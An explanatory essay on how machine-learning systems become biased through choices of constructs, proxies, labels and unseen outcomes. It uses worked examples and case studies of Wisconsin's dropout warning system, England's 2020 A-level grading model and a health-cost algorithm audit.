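# Where bias enters machine-learning systems: choices about constructs, measurements, unseen outcomes and human labels

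## How a system gets its target, and why a perfect sample is not enough

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from recorded cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, courts to estimate the risk of another arrest, and online platforms to find abusive comments. Some of these systems have served one group of people worse than another, which is usually called algorithmic bias. The best-known cause is an unrepresentative sample. For example, a face-recognition system works badly on dark-skinned women if its builders had few pictures of them. But builders also choose what the system should predict, which record to use as a measure of it, what to do about outcomes nobody observed, and whose judgement counts as the right answer. Each of these choice points affects who gains and who loses, and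 a bad choice can do harm even when the sample is large and representative.

### Learning from labels

Most of these systems use supervised learning. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) explains it with the example of a lender that wants to screen applicants. The lender gathers records of, say, 1,000 past borrowers, each of whom is one example. The features are what the lender knew at the time of the application (income, occupation, debts). The label is the answer the program should learn to give, in this case whether the borrower repaid the loan. The team might train the program on 600 examples, use 100 to compare versions of it, and keep 300 for a final test.

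A model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns features into a prediction. Training adjusts those numbers to make the average error on the labels as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of borrower i, yᵢ for the label, f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the label. If the label is 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "did not", the model minimizes squared error by predicting, for each kind of applicant, the share whose label is 1. The team then tests the model on the 300 examples it set aside and picks a cutoff score for granting a loan.

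In that formula, only yᵢ represents the right answer. Creditworthiness, which the lender cares about, does not appear. If the labels don't capture it, searching longer for better numbers won't recover it, and the final test won't reveal the problem because the test examples have the same kind of label.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. Harmful bias systematically disadvantages a group in a way that is hard to justify. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a similar definition, in which a system's outputs favour some people over others "without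 a justified reason". Unlike the statistical definition, this one requires a moral judgement about whether a disparity is justified, and people can disagree about that.

Statistical bias and harmful bias can each occur without the other. In *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), the philosopher Catherine Stinson imagines researchers who pin the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a noticeboard. Tall people sign up more often, so the estimate of average height comes out too high, but nobody is worse off. Stinson also describes how Toronto-area school boards sorted online pupils into virtual classes alphabetically in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers, the classes at the end of the alphabet had none, and pupils with surnames beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. This involved no statistical bias, because nobody had estimated anything. Stinson also once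 supervised an exam hall for about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z, all but one of them Asian. That sorting was just as lopsided, but it harmed nobody because the hall had the same desks and lighting as every other hall.

### A complete sample with the wrong answer

A made-up case shows how statistical bias in the labels leads to harm. In each of two groups, A and B, 20% of people have an illness. Doctors diagnose and record 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B, and they never record the illness in a healthy person. A hospital trains a model on the recorded diagnoses of everyone in both groups, so its sample is perfect.

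The share of people with a recorded diagnosis is 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% in group A and 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% in group B. The model learns these rates. More data reduce only the random error. With 100 people from group B, the estimate of 12% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points; with a million people, the standard error is about 0.03 points, but the eight-point gap between 12% and the true 20% remains. Recruiting extra people from group B doesn't help either, because the same doctors diagnose them.

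Now suppose that risk varies from person to person, that the recording rates hold at every level of risk, and that the hospital offers screening to anyone with a score of 15% or more. A person in group A reaches that score at a true risk of about 17% (0.15 / 0.90), while a person in group B needs a true risk of 25% (0.15 / 0.60). Deleting the column that records group membership would close this gap only if nothing else in the file, such as a postcode, separated the groups.

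The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Suresh and Guttag note that medical models often use "diagnosed with a condition" to stand for "has the condition", and they cite research that found gender and racial disparities in diagnosis where doctors have to assess pain. They also tell two stories to show when more data help. In the first, a medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. In the second, her colleague trains a model to rate job candidates from their CVs, using human ratings as labels, and it rates women lower than men. He adds many more women's CVs, but nothing changes because their labels are the same kind of human ratings.

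### From construct to model

Several decisions separate the idea a lender or doctor has in mind from the number a model predicts. The idea is a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness. The target outcome, which researchers write as Y*, is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, and it often goes unrecorded. The proxy, Y, is the recorded quantity the model predicts instead, and a label is the proxy's value for one example. A construct's operationalization is the rule that turns it into something recorded.

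| Link | What someone decides | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct to target outcome | Which outcome would show that a person has the quality | "Creditworthy" comes to mean "would repay this loan" |
| Target outcome to proxy | Which recorded quantity will stand for that outcome | A default in the lender's books, after some number of missed months |
| Proxy to label | Where each value comes from, and for whom | Payment records, which exist only for people who got a loan |
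| Label to model | Which features to use, which errors to penalise and how heavily | Income stays in, postcode goes out, and a missed default costs as much as a good borrower turned away |

Even the second row is debatable. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) points out that creditors have to choose how many months of missed payments count as a default. The third row has a problem that researchers call selective labels, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have paid.

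Data scientists seldom work down this table from the top. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare, and found that they mostly start from the data at hand. They judge a candidate target by its validity (whether it captures the construct), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources it needs. When a candidate falls short on one of these criteria, they swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one. So they may choose a target because a model predicts it well, which is no evidence that it captures the construct. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how often that happens, but they show that people choose the target, and sometimes change it partway through a project.

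Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, think this order of work is a mistake. They want the people concerned to discuss goals and risks before anyone looks at the data. The data often fit badly, they explain, because institutions collect most of their records for their own operations, such as billing, rather than to train models. They call the result a proxy-construct mismatch, as when graduation stands for academic success or hospital readmission for quality of care. The interview study counters that this sort of advice assumes a team can collect data designed for its purpose, and most teams can't. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a team that decides what it wants before looking at the data will at least know how far short the proxy falls, even if it has to use the data it has.

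### Two maps of what can go wrong

Suresh and Guttag follow a system through its whole life and find seven sources of harm.

- Historical bias: the world is unjust, and an accurate model carries the injustice forward. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers computed from large bodies of text, link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
- Representation bias: the sample contains too little of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China.
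- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a poorer one for some groups. Arrests stand for crime, though police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Words in a Chicago teenager's post that look aggressive to an outsider may be a local rapper's lyrics. (The name has nothing to do with merging several people's answers into one label.)
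- Learning bias: the training method widens existing gaps. When engineers shrink a model to save space, accuracy can drop most on rare kinds of example.
- Evaluation bias: the test data don't resemble the people the system will meet. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so failures on them barely moved the score.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something it was not built to do, as when judges consult a tool for predicting re-offending to decide the length of a sentence.

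They also write the process as a series of functions. The function s draws the sample from the population, and t turns what the label should capture into the recorded label. Collecting more data changes s but not t. In the illness example, the problem is entirely in t, so a complete sample did not help.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers only the label, but in more depth. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows run from the features X and the unobservables Z (facts that a human decision-maker could use but the data do not contain) to a decision D, such as whether to treat a patient, and from D to the target outcome Y* and its proxy Y. A measurement step links Y* to Y. Plain lines join X and Z to the outcomes because the direction of cause varies. A disease can cause a test result, or a patient's history can cause the disease.

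The five sources of "target variable bias" correspond to parts of this diagram. Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y* and Y. Intervention effects arise because D changes the outcome, so a patient saved by treatment looks in the records like one who was never at risk. Selective labels arise because the records contain the outcome only under the decision actually made. Selection bias occurs where X or Z influenced past decisions, which leaves some groups over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes. Confounding occurs where Z influenced both the decision and the outcome. In tasks where the decision does not affect the outcome, such as judging the nutritional content of a meal, only measurement error remains.

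Guerdan and colleagues also separate measurement from prediction. Builders can check a prediction against examples they held back, but they can't check a measurement that way because the data don't include Y*. To find problems that an accuracy test misses, they recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare tools in which people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what worries remain. In the illness example, a perfect predictor of recorded diagnoses would still miss 10% of the sick people in group A and 40% of those in group B.

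The two maps overlap at measurement and differ almost everywhere else. Suresh and Guttag's seven sources include badly measured features, training methods, test data and misuse after launch, all of which the causal diagram deliberately omits. They also include historical injustice, which the diagram excludes because its makers define bias as a gap between Y* and Y, and an injustice that is accurately recorded leaves no gap. Suresh and Guttag mention that decisions shape later data, but they have no separate entry for what would have happened to a person had the decision been different, or for facts a doctor saw but never wrote down. Either can distort the labels even when the proxy is good. Neither map has a separate entry for the stage that Schwartz and colleagues call pre-design, when somebody decides how to frame the problem and whether it needs AI at all.

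### Does "the data are biased" explain anything?

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening photographs turned a blurry but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the tool had learned from pictures of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. A bitter public argument followed, in which his best-known critic was Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team.

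LeCun may well have been right about that tool, and the remedy he implied has serious support. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, finds strong moral arguments for large, diverse and representative datasets, but grants that nobody has worked out how to collect them in practice. The slogan still has problems as a general account. Suresh and Guttag object that it treats data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it, though they don't call it false. If "biased data" means an unrepresentative sample, the illness example refutes the slogan. Widening the term to include any fault in the data, including the labels, would cover the example, but the slogan would then no longer tell anyone what to fix.

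Some researchers go further and hold that design is itself a source of bias. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that some designs do less harm than others, and that changing the design can take fewer resources than gathering comprehensive data. Hooker writes that repairs to the data, such as re-weighting the examples, require knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and having complete labels for protected attributes and every variable that could stand in for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper that takes up the argument, says that builders rarely have both.

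Stinson's strongest example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020. The pandemic had cancelled the final exams, so officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers gave. The model drew on every school's past results, with no school missing. But it tied students so closely to their school's record that nobody could get the top grade at a school that had never produced one. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. The data did reflect unequal schooling, but a different model could have used the same records without capping a student's grade at the best that earlier pupils had managed. Other evidence that design causes bias is less clear-cut. For example, shrinking a model hurts rare groups partly because they are rare, so both the data and the design contribute to the harm.

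In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) tested how much design decisions matter when the data stay the same. They built 61,440 versions of a system that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance, using every combination of nine routine decisions, such as the type of model, the cutoff and whether to drop race as a feature. Their fairness measure is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either how often a model correctly predicts coverage or how often it wrongly does so, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1. The versions' scores covered the entire scale and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19).

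This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and in a group that small a handful of people can push the largest gap close to 1. The choice of how to split the data into training and test sets mattered most, which suggests that some of the spread reflects who happened to be in the test set.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the target that the models predicted. Using a synthetic version of the patient records from a well-known study of health costs as a proxy for health need, they trained models on the same patients and features to predict total cost, avoidable cost or number of active chronic illnesses. Each model then picked the 3% of patients at highest risk. The models differed by less than 5 percentage points on most measures of how much cost and illness the chosen patients accounted for,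 but by more than 10 points in the share of those patients who were Black.

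## Deciding what a "good student" is

Watson-Daniels and colleagues could swap one target for another because the patient records already contained all of them. Before a team can choose a target, somebody has to decide what the construct means. A college that wants a program to help pick its students might define a good student as one who earns high grades, finishes the degree on time, learns a lot from a low start, finds well-paid work afterwards, or helps other people.

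Suppose three applicants compete for one place, and the college can foresee exactly how each would turn out. The figures are invented.

| Definition | Ana | Ben | Cara | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final grade average (out of 4) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Years taken to finish the degree | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | Ben, Ana, Cara |
| Points gained on a test between entry and graduation | 5 | 15 | 30 | Cara, Ben, Ana |
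| Salary five years after graduating | $45,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | Ben, Cara, Ana |
| Hours spent tutoring other students | 60 | 10 | 300 | Cara, Ana, Ben |

The five definitions produce five of the six possible rankings of the three students. Ana gets the place under one definition, and Ben and Cara each get it under two, even though every prediction is perfect.

If the college combines all five, it still has to choose how much weight to give each one, and equal weights are also a choice. If it adds up each applicant's ranks and takes the lowest total, Ben wins with 9, ahead of Cara with 10 and Ana with 11. But if it counts tutoring twice, Cara wins with 11, ahead of Ben with 12 and Ana with 13.

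### Why data can't pick the definition

The argument that choosing a target is partly a value judgement runs as follows:

1. "Good student" has several defensible meanings.
2. Different meanings favour different people.
3. Data cannot tell a college which meaning to adopt.
4. So whoever chooses the target is making, in part, a value judgement.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published a well-known version of the argument in 2016, and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) sets it out for the Council of Europe in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, so the builders of a spam filter have little to decide. There is no such agreement about good employees, so a company that wants a program to sort job applications has to define the category itself. It might choose the people who sell the most or those who are never late.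 Suppose poorer people live further from work, and traffic or bad public transport makes them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a punctuality target puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the rest of the job better.

Kizilcec and Lee (2020) write in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* that a student's success at college could mean academic work, extracurricular activities or community service, and that the right measure also depends on what the college is trying to achieve.

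The third premise is the most open to challenge, because data do bear on the choice. If a college found that its grades had no connection with how its graduates fare at work, the case for grades would be weaker, but only for people who already think that work matters. Learning that a model predicts salaries more accurately than it predicts grades would not help the college choose between them, because that shows only which outcome is easier to predict.

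Some definitions are plainly better than others, but the argument holds as long as two reasonable ones rank people differently. Most of the five in the table are reasonable for some college.

An institution's mission can sometimes settle what a good student is. A college founded to train rural doctors can reasonably count how many of its graduates practise in the countryside. The data scientist then has no value judgement left to make, because the founders made it, which is an improvement if they had more right to decide. But if a mission statement lists several aims without weighting them, the college still has the same problem with Ana, Ben and Cara.

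Defenders of prediction can also reply that a narrow target is at least open to inspection. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort its applications, trained on files from earlier years. A good applicant was, in effect, someone the previous selectors would have admitted. Those selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. A college that predicts grades has an explicit target, which critics can challenge if the college tells people what it is. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit target to an unspoken one, but not to prefer grades to the other four definitions.

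### College grades as the target

Grades are a convenient measure of a good student because every college records them. Kizilcec and Lee argue that gaps in grade averages between demographic groups may not reflect real differences in success. They name three causes: unequal access to learning resources, bias among graders, and stereotype threat, in which the fear of confirming a stereotype about one's group harms performance. A model trained on grades will learn the correlation between background and grades, whatever its cause.

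These causes create different problems. If two students hand in equally good essays and one gets a lower mark, the label is wrong, like the missing diagnoses in the illness example. But a student who works 25 hours a week in a shop may learn less, and a low grade may describe that student's work correctly. The grade is accurate if a good student is one who knows a lot at the end, but misleading if a good student is one who makes the most of limited time. Stereotype threat falls somewhere between these cases, because the student knows the material but does badly in the exam.

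Graders do add bias, but it is usually small and is not always in the direction people expect. The best evidence comes from English schools rather than colleges. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) reviews studies that compare teachers' judgements with exam results. One study of 11-year-olds found that teachers gave lower marks than outside markers did to Black pupils, pupils on free school meals and pupils with special educational needs. But studies of teachers' predictions for university applicants tend to find more generous treatment of Black and Asian students. The most consistent finding is a small bias against pupils with special educational needs.

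Replacing grades with graduation does not remove the racial gaps. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 and later attended four-year colleges to train models that predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who did earn one, the models wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students. Some bias-reduction techniques narrowed the gaps in predictions, but none eliminated them.

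Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, take the target as given. They argue that a preference for fairness should not change how a college makes its predictions, only how it uses them, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups. They also argue against hiding race from the model. In their college-admissions example, including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

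For example, suppose group A has had coaching for the admissions test and group B has not. Students from group A who score 60 average 3.0 at college, while students from group B with the same score average 3.3. In both groups, a score five points higher corresponds to a college average 0.15 higher. A model that isn't given group membership, trained on equal numbers from each group at every score, predicts 3.15 for anyone who scores 60 and 3.30 for anyone who scores 65. It therefore ranks a group A applicant with 65 above a group B applicant with 60, although the first will average 3.15 and the second 3.30. A model that includes group membership ranks them correctly. With that model, the college admits more people from group B, and its students earn better grades. If group B students instead earned lower grades than group A students with the same score, including group membership would lower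 group B's predictions, and the college would need separate cutoffs to admit as many of them.

This result does not resolve Kizilcec and Lee's objection, because "efficiency" here means higher grades. If graders mark group B down by 0.2 for the same work, the model will accurately predict the lower marks. A college that knew about this penalty could offset it by lowering group B's cutoff by 0.2, but it could not detect the penalty from grades alone. Kleinberg and colleagues are persuasive about what a college should do once it has a good target, but they do not show that grades are a good target. American colleges also have less room to apply their result now, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

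### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which scored middle-school students across the state. The construct was a student's need for help. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page defines the score as the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that a student graduates within four years of entering high school. The department explains elsewhere that, despite its name, the system predicted whether a student would either drop out or take longer than four years to finish, so a student who needed a fifth year counted as a failure. Gándara and colleagues used a more lenient measure for college students, counting any bachelor's degree earned within eight years of the expected end of high school.

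The system used more than 40 features, including attendance, suspensions, test scores, changes of school, family income and race. Each year the state trained a new model for each grade on the five latest cohorts whose outcomes it knew. It then sorted students by comparing the score, plus or minus a margin of error, with a threshold of 78.5:

- High risk: score + margin < 78.5
- Low risk: score − margin > 78.5
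- Moderate risk: everyone else

The margin was about 3 points for most students, so a student with a score of 75 got a high-risk label even though that score meant three in four similar students had graduated on time. Each year, about 11% of students got a high-risk label and 6% a moderate-risk label. High-school counsellors used the labels to decide which new students to look at first.

In April 2023 the news organisation The Markup published an investigation of the system. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a later Markup piece by two Black students from a Milwaukee suburb, reports that the investigation found the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White ones. The students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, had learned about the system from the reporter. Newton objected that being called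 "high risk" discourages students. Townsend wanted the state to use the information to improve schools instead of labelling children.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the fullest evaluation, is more favourable about the system's predictions but less so about its usefulness. It followed about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. Overall, the scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but they ranked students in roughly the right order.

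The three-quarters figure can't describe all the predictions, since the low-risk labels were nearly always right. It comes close to describing the high-risk labels, because most students who got one did graduate. With a threshold as high as 78.5, one would expect most of them to graduate even if the model were good.

Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students and understated the chances of graduating more for White students than for non-White students. An 80% graduation rate corresponded to a score of around 35 for White students and closer to 60 for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

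Both findings can be true because false alarms can be measured as a share of all alarms or as a share of the students who graduate on time. Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 Black students, with on-time graduation rates of 94% and 75%, roughly Wisconsin's figures for 2019–20. The system labels 50 of the White students high-risk, 40 of whom graduate on time, and 400 of the Black students, 240 of whom do. Then 80% of the alarms about White students are false, compared with 60% of those about Black students. But among the students who graduate on time, 4% of the White students had a false alarm (40 of 940), compared with 32% of the Black students (240 of 750).

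Which count matters more depends on the label's effect. If it mainly brings help, the non-White students who come later in the queue than White students at the same risk have the stronger complaint. If it mainly brings low expectations, the Black students who were going to graduate anyway do. The department's defence, quoted by PBS Wisconsin, assumes that the label brings help. It said the system used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present".

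Did it change course? Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the high-risk cutoff, who were almost identical except for the label. They wanted to estimate

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score + margin = 78.5]

where Y(high) is 1 if a student would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 otherwise, Y(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label, and E is the average over students at the cutoff. The estimate was a gain of 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. For the step from low to moderate risk it was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

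The labels may still have had an effect that the study could not detect. Only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk cutoff, too few to distinguish a gain of 5 points from zero. A gain that size would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study also could not measure the effect on students far below the cutoff. Still, nobody has shown that a decade of labelling helped. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a federal trial of a different warning system in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in the other outcomes it measured.

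They then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on every feature and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. Of the 11% of students the full model ranked at highest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked highest by the school-level model. They assume that help adds 5 percentage points to any student's chance of graduating on time, so giving it to either group would raise the state's graduation rate by 0.55 points (0.11 × 5).

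That assumption matters because help can only change the result for students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time. They make up 39 of every 100 students picked by the full model and 32 of every 100 picked by the school-level one. If help gets one in eight of them to graduate on time, helping 100 students picked by the full model adds 4.9 on-time graduates, compared with 4 for the school-level model. So individual scores might be useful, though perhaps not enough to justify collecting the data and labelling children.

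The two models also flag different students. The full model's group was nearly 63% male, compared with 52.5% for the school-level model, and had lower test scores. The main drawback of the school-level model is that it misses struggling students in successful schools. It works as well as it does because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

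The weak evidence of benefit also created a legal problem. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson explains that American civil-rights law lets governments use race only in a narrow way and for a compelling purpose. She writes that preventing dropout sounds like a compelling purpose, but not if the system doesn't keep any students from dropping out. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told her that the evaluation's findings were alarming.

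The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told school districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS and a sister system for college and career readiness from 12 October 2023. It said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students, and did not mention accuracy or race. In August 2026 the department still said on its page that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

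Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This doesn't show that schools manage better without the warnings, because students who graduated on time that year were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running.

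### What an A-level grade meant in 2020

Wisconsin's officials chose their target with little public argument, but in England the 2020 grading model that Stinson criticises set off a national dispute about what a grade means. That year's exams were cancelled, including the A-levels that most English university applicants take at 18. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by the exams regulator Ofqual, ministers wanted each student to get the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam, and the overall distribution of grades to look like that of other years.

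These two instructions conflict. If ten students each have a 70% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B, the most likely grade for each of them is an A, so the first instruction gives ten As. Real exams would have produced about seven As and three Bs, so a teacher who followed the first instruction perfectly would have awarded too many As to satisfy the second.

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Ofqual attributed this to optimism, and almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. But the arithmetic would have raised grades even if no teacher had been optimistic.

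Ofqual gave priority to the distribution. Its model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. Teachers' rankings then helped determine who got which grade. In the example, the three lowest-ranked students would get the Bs, although each had the same 70% chance of an A as everyone else. For small groups, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

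The model did fairly well by its own standard. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, its predictions were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. But it lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had submitted, as The Independent's *Worst-case scenario* reported, and students protested. Within days, the government let them keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

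People also disagreed about whether the model had been unfair to poorer students. The losses at state schools that Stinson describes are relative to the teachers' grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the grading models in all four UK nations, reports that gaps between groups did not widen. The regulators had checked whether gaps grew, so a model that preserved existing inequality could pass. That test is reasonable if a grade is a forecast of an exam result, but much less so if the student earns the grade, because then the school's history should not affect it.

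Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Schools Week's *Ex-Ofqual chair gross miscalculation caused 2020 exams fiasco* (2021) reports that Roger Taylor, who had chaired Ofqual, instead blamed policy choices and a misjudgement of how it is acceptable to treat people. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* quotes an earlier letter in which he admitted that the approach lost public confidence even where it operated "exactly as we had intended". According to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*, Taylor said that Ofqual had advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams or delay them. The case also suggests that a stated mission does not settle what to predict. Ministers had said in writing what a grade should represent, but they had asked for two incompatible things, and many of the people affected accepted neither.

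The teachers' grades that replaced the model's may legitimately measure a different construct from exam grades. Stratton and colleagues point out that exams partly test skill at taking exams, while teachers may count attitude or steady work. The 2020 grades were about half a grade higher on average than those of earlier years, but their relationship to students' backgrounds barely changed. Boys' usual lead at A-level narrowed slightly. Teachers interviewed by Ofqual said that boys are more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which was hard to reflect in grades in a year without exams. The narrower gap may therefore reflect a slight bias towards girls, a real change in attainment, or a definition of a good student that gives less credit for cramming.

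## Using health care cost to stand for health need

People might agree that a hospital should give extra nursing to the patients who need it most, but medical records don't measure need directly. Anyone who wants a program to find those patients therefore has to choose a recorded quantity to stand for need. American health systems and insurers mostly chose the cost of care. The best-known study of the consequences is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, an audit by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019).

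### The audit

High-risk care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Their developers assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. This assumption lets them try to predict who will be ill, which is easier than predicting whom the programme would help.

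Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital that used one of these tools. They had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and medical records showing how ill the patients turned out to be. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th. The tool's features included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

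Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier research on blood sugar suggests that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

The researchers simulated swaps between patients to see how much this affected access to the programme. They compared a White patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

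The 46.5% measures how large the gap was. It is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, information no model has in advance, and could only move places from White patients to Black patients.

Black patients were much sicker than White patients on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions each compared with 1.2. A hospital that didn't account for this difference could easily have been reassured by its selections, because Black patients made up 17.7% of the people selected but only about 12% of the sample.

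### How an accurate forecast of cost misjudges need

The tool's label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, along with mistrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor.

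Simple arithmetic shows how this spending gap affects the choice of patients. Suppose that care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A and $800 in group B, and that the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000. Even if the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, the need required for a place is:

- Group A: 9,000 / 1,000 = 9
- Group B: 9,000 / 800 = 11.25

A group B patient with a need of 11 costs $8,800 and does not qualify, while a group A patient with a need of 9 does. The level of need required to qualify is 25% higher for group B, close to the 26% gap in chronic conditions that the audit found at the 97th percentile.

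A standard test for bias would miss this. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | score, Black] = E[Y | score, White]

The audited tool was nearly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. In the invented example, the tool is perfectly calibrated for cost, because everyone with a score of $9,000 costs $9,000. But their needs are 9 in group A and 11.25 in group B. If patients with a given score have an expected cost of r dollars in both groups, their expected need is r/1,000 in group A and r/800 in group B. When the two groups' costs per unit of need differ, no score can be calibrated for both cost and need.

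Past spending, like the postcode in the illness example, could separate the groups even though the tool left out race. Suppose instead that a model's only feature is need, perhaps from a complete list of diagnoses, and that the two groups are equally large at every level of need. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it predicts $900 per unit of need for everyone and admits both groups at a need of 10. This treats equal need equally but fails the calibration test on cost. Among patients with a score of $9,000, group A patients cost $10,000 and group B patients cost $8,000. If a developer then added last year's spending as a feature, the model would become more accurate and pass the test, but it would again require greater need for admission from group B.

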